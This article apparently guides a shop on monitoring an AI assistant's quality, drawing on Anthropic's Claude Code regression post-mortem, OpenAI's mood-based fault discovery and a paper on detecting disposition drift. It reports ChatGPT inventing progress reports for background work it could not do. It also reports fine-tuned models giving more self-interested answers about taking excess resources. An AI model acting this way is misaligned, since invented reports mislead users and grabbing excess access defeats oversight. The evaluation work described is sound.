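The first bug was hard to see because a fault that affects few conversations barely changes the overall failure rate. If 0.8% of the shop's conversations went to a faulty server and all of them failed, the rate would rise only from 5% to about 5.8%. But the bug was serious for the people it affected, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

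Recording which server and version handled each conversation would make such a fault much easier to find. About 96 of 12,000 conversations scored in a month would have gone to the faulty server. Five failures among them would be normal, and 30 would be an obvious problem.

Anthropic had tested changes on small groups first, but its evaluations were noisy and missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. Running them there matters because a test on a separate copy of the model would not have passed through the faulty routing.

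### Claude Code in 2026

The next spring, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Replies came sooner, but users found the agent less intelligent |
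| Software cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful |
| An instruction limited the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. At first, neither staff use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems users reported. Many staff used a different build from the public one. The caching bug got past code reviews, automated tests and staff use. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

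The lower effort setting was a different kind of mistake. Tests had shown that it gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, and the company misjudged which difference mattered more to users.

The length instruction had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the length instruction. The post gives no margin of error, and a drop on one of many evaluations could be due to chance. But the same drop in two models is better evidence than a drop in one, and little is lost by removing an instruction. The shop's own 1,000-item comparison could barely detect a loss of about that size.

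Users can sometimes provide better evidence than complaints. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude Code had shifted from researching first to editing first. These symptoms closely matched the causes Anthropic identified, though its post doesn't confirm every claim in the analysis.

Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact public build. It also said it would test every change to the instructions on each model, continue the line-by-line removals, and add soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce quality. The shop can copy the cheapest of these measures by having staff use the assistant through the same website as customers.

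### Finding faults nobody has listed

A scored sample measures only the faults that someone has defined. In January 2026, Sheahan described OpenAI's method for finding other faults. Model judges search for past conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, and assess whether ChatGPT did something that might have caused it. They then group the problems into themes.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. In one, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and made up progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another, ChatGPT answered an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro with code that deleted whole rows without a backup. That code would have passed a test that checked only whether it ran.

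As a check, the judges compared conversations with different models and found known differences, such as that GPT-5 is less colloquial than GPT-4o and makes fewer untrue statements. Newer judges also did better on a test set labeled by human experts.

The method finds faults but doesn't measure how common they are. If 4% of the shop's conversations contain a fault, and 8% of those with a worsening mood do, reading 100 conversations with a worsening mood would turn up about eight with faults, instead of about four in a random 100. But it would miss many of the faults that please customers, such as flattery or a promise of money the policy doesn't allow. The shop should therefore read some cheerful conversations too, and add a regression test for any new fault it finds.

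### Measuring drift in a model's tendencies

Some changes are too subtle for customers to notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a test for changes in dispositions between two versions of a model. Dispositions are stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. The main test of self-interest, for example, has 30 questions about whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needs. Each question comes in six wordings, and the analysis pairs the two versions' answers to the same wording.

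Kaplan checked the instrument much as a laboratory checks a scale. In the null test, each model answered everything twice, so the true difference was zero. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of 40 cases, as chance would predict. For the positive controls, he trained models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that were subtly harmful. The table shows the change in how often Qwen3.5-9B gave the aligned answer about self-interest, compared with a version trained only on correct advice:

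| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model looked unchanged until 90% of the training answers were harmful, but with reasoning off, a large change appeared at a much lower percentage. A company that tests a model with reasoning on and later turns it off to save time could therefore release a fault that its test missed. A single overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run, an average over seven dispositions showed no clear change, although self-interested answers had become much more common.

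The smallest shift the instrument could detect was about three points with reasoning on and 6.5 to 11 points in other conditions. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel when it scores both versions. The null test can't establish this because it compares a model with itself, and the judge may make different errors when it scores a changed model.

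The experiments used two small open models and deliberate retraining, so they don't show how well the instrument would detect a supplier's update. The questions also looked like test questions. The shop can still use the null test with little effort by running its fixed items twice on an unchanged system. The differences between the two runs show how much apparent drift is only noise.

### Protecting customers' privacy

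These methods require a person or program to read customers' conversations. Sheahan used only conversations from users whose settings allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and redacted direct quotations in the published examples. The shop should tell customers what it reads and why, and get their consent where the law requires it. Software can replace names, addresses and order numbers before staff or a model judge sees the text.

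Removing names doesn't always hide who customers are, since a complaint about an engraved wedding gift may identify the couple. The shop should limit who can read the conversations and delete them after a fixed time. Its reports should give totals by theme, such as "42 complaints about late refunds", and leave out groups of only a few customers.

Consent can also bias the sample. Suppose 60% of customers consent and 4% of their conversations fail, compared with 8% for the rest. The sample will show a failure rate of 4%, but the overall rate is 5.6%. For faults that code can detect, such as a refund to the wrong account, the shop can count failures across all orders without anyone reading a message.

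Privacy rules can also slow repairs. In 2025, Anthropic's internal controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. The company kept the controls and said it would build better tools for investigating problems users report. The shop could add a "report this answer" button that asks the customer for permission to share that one conversation with staff.
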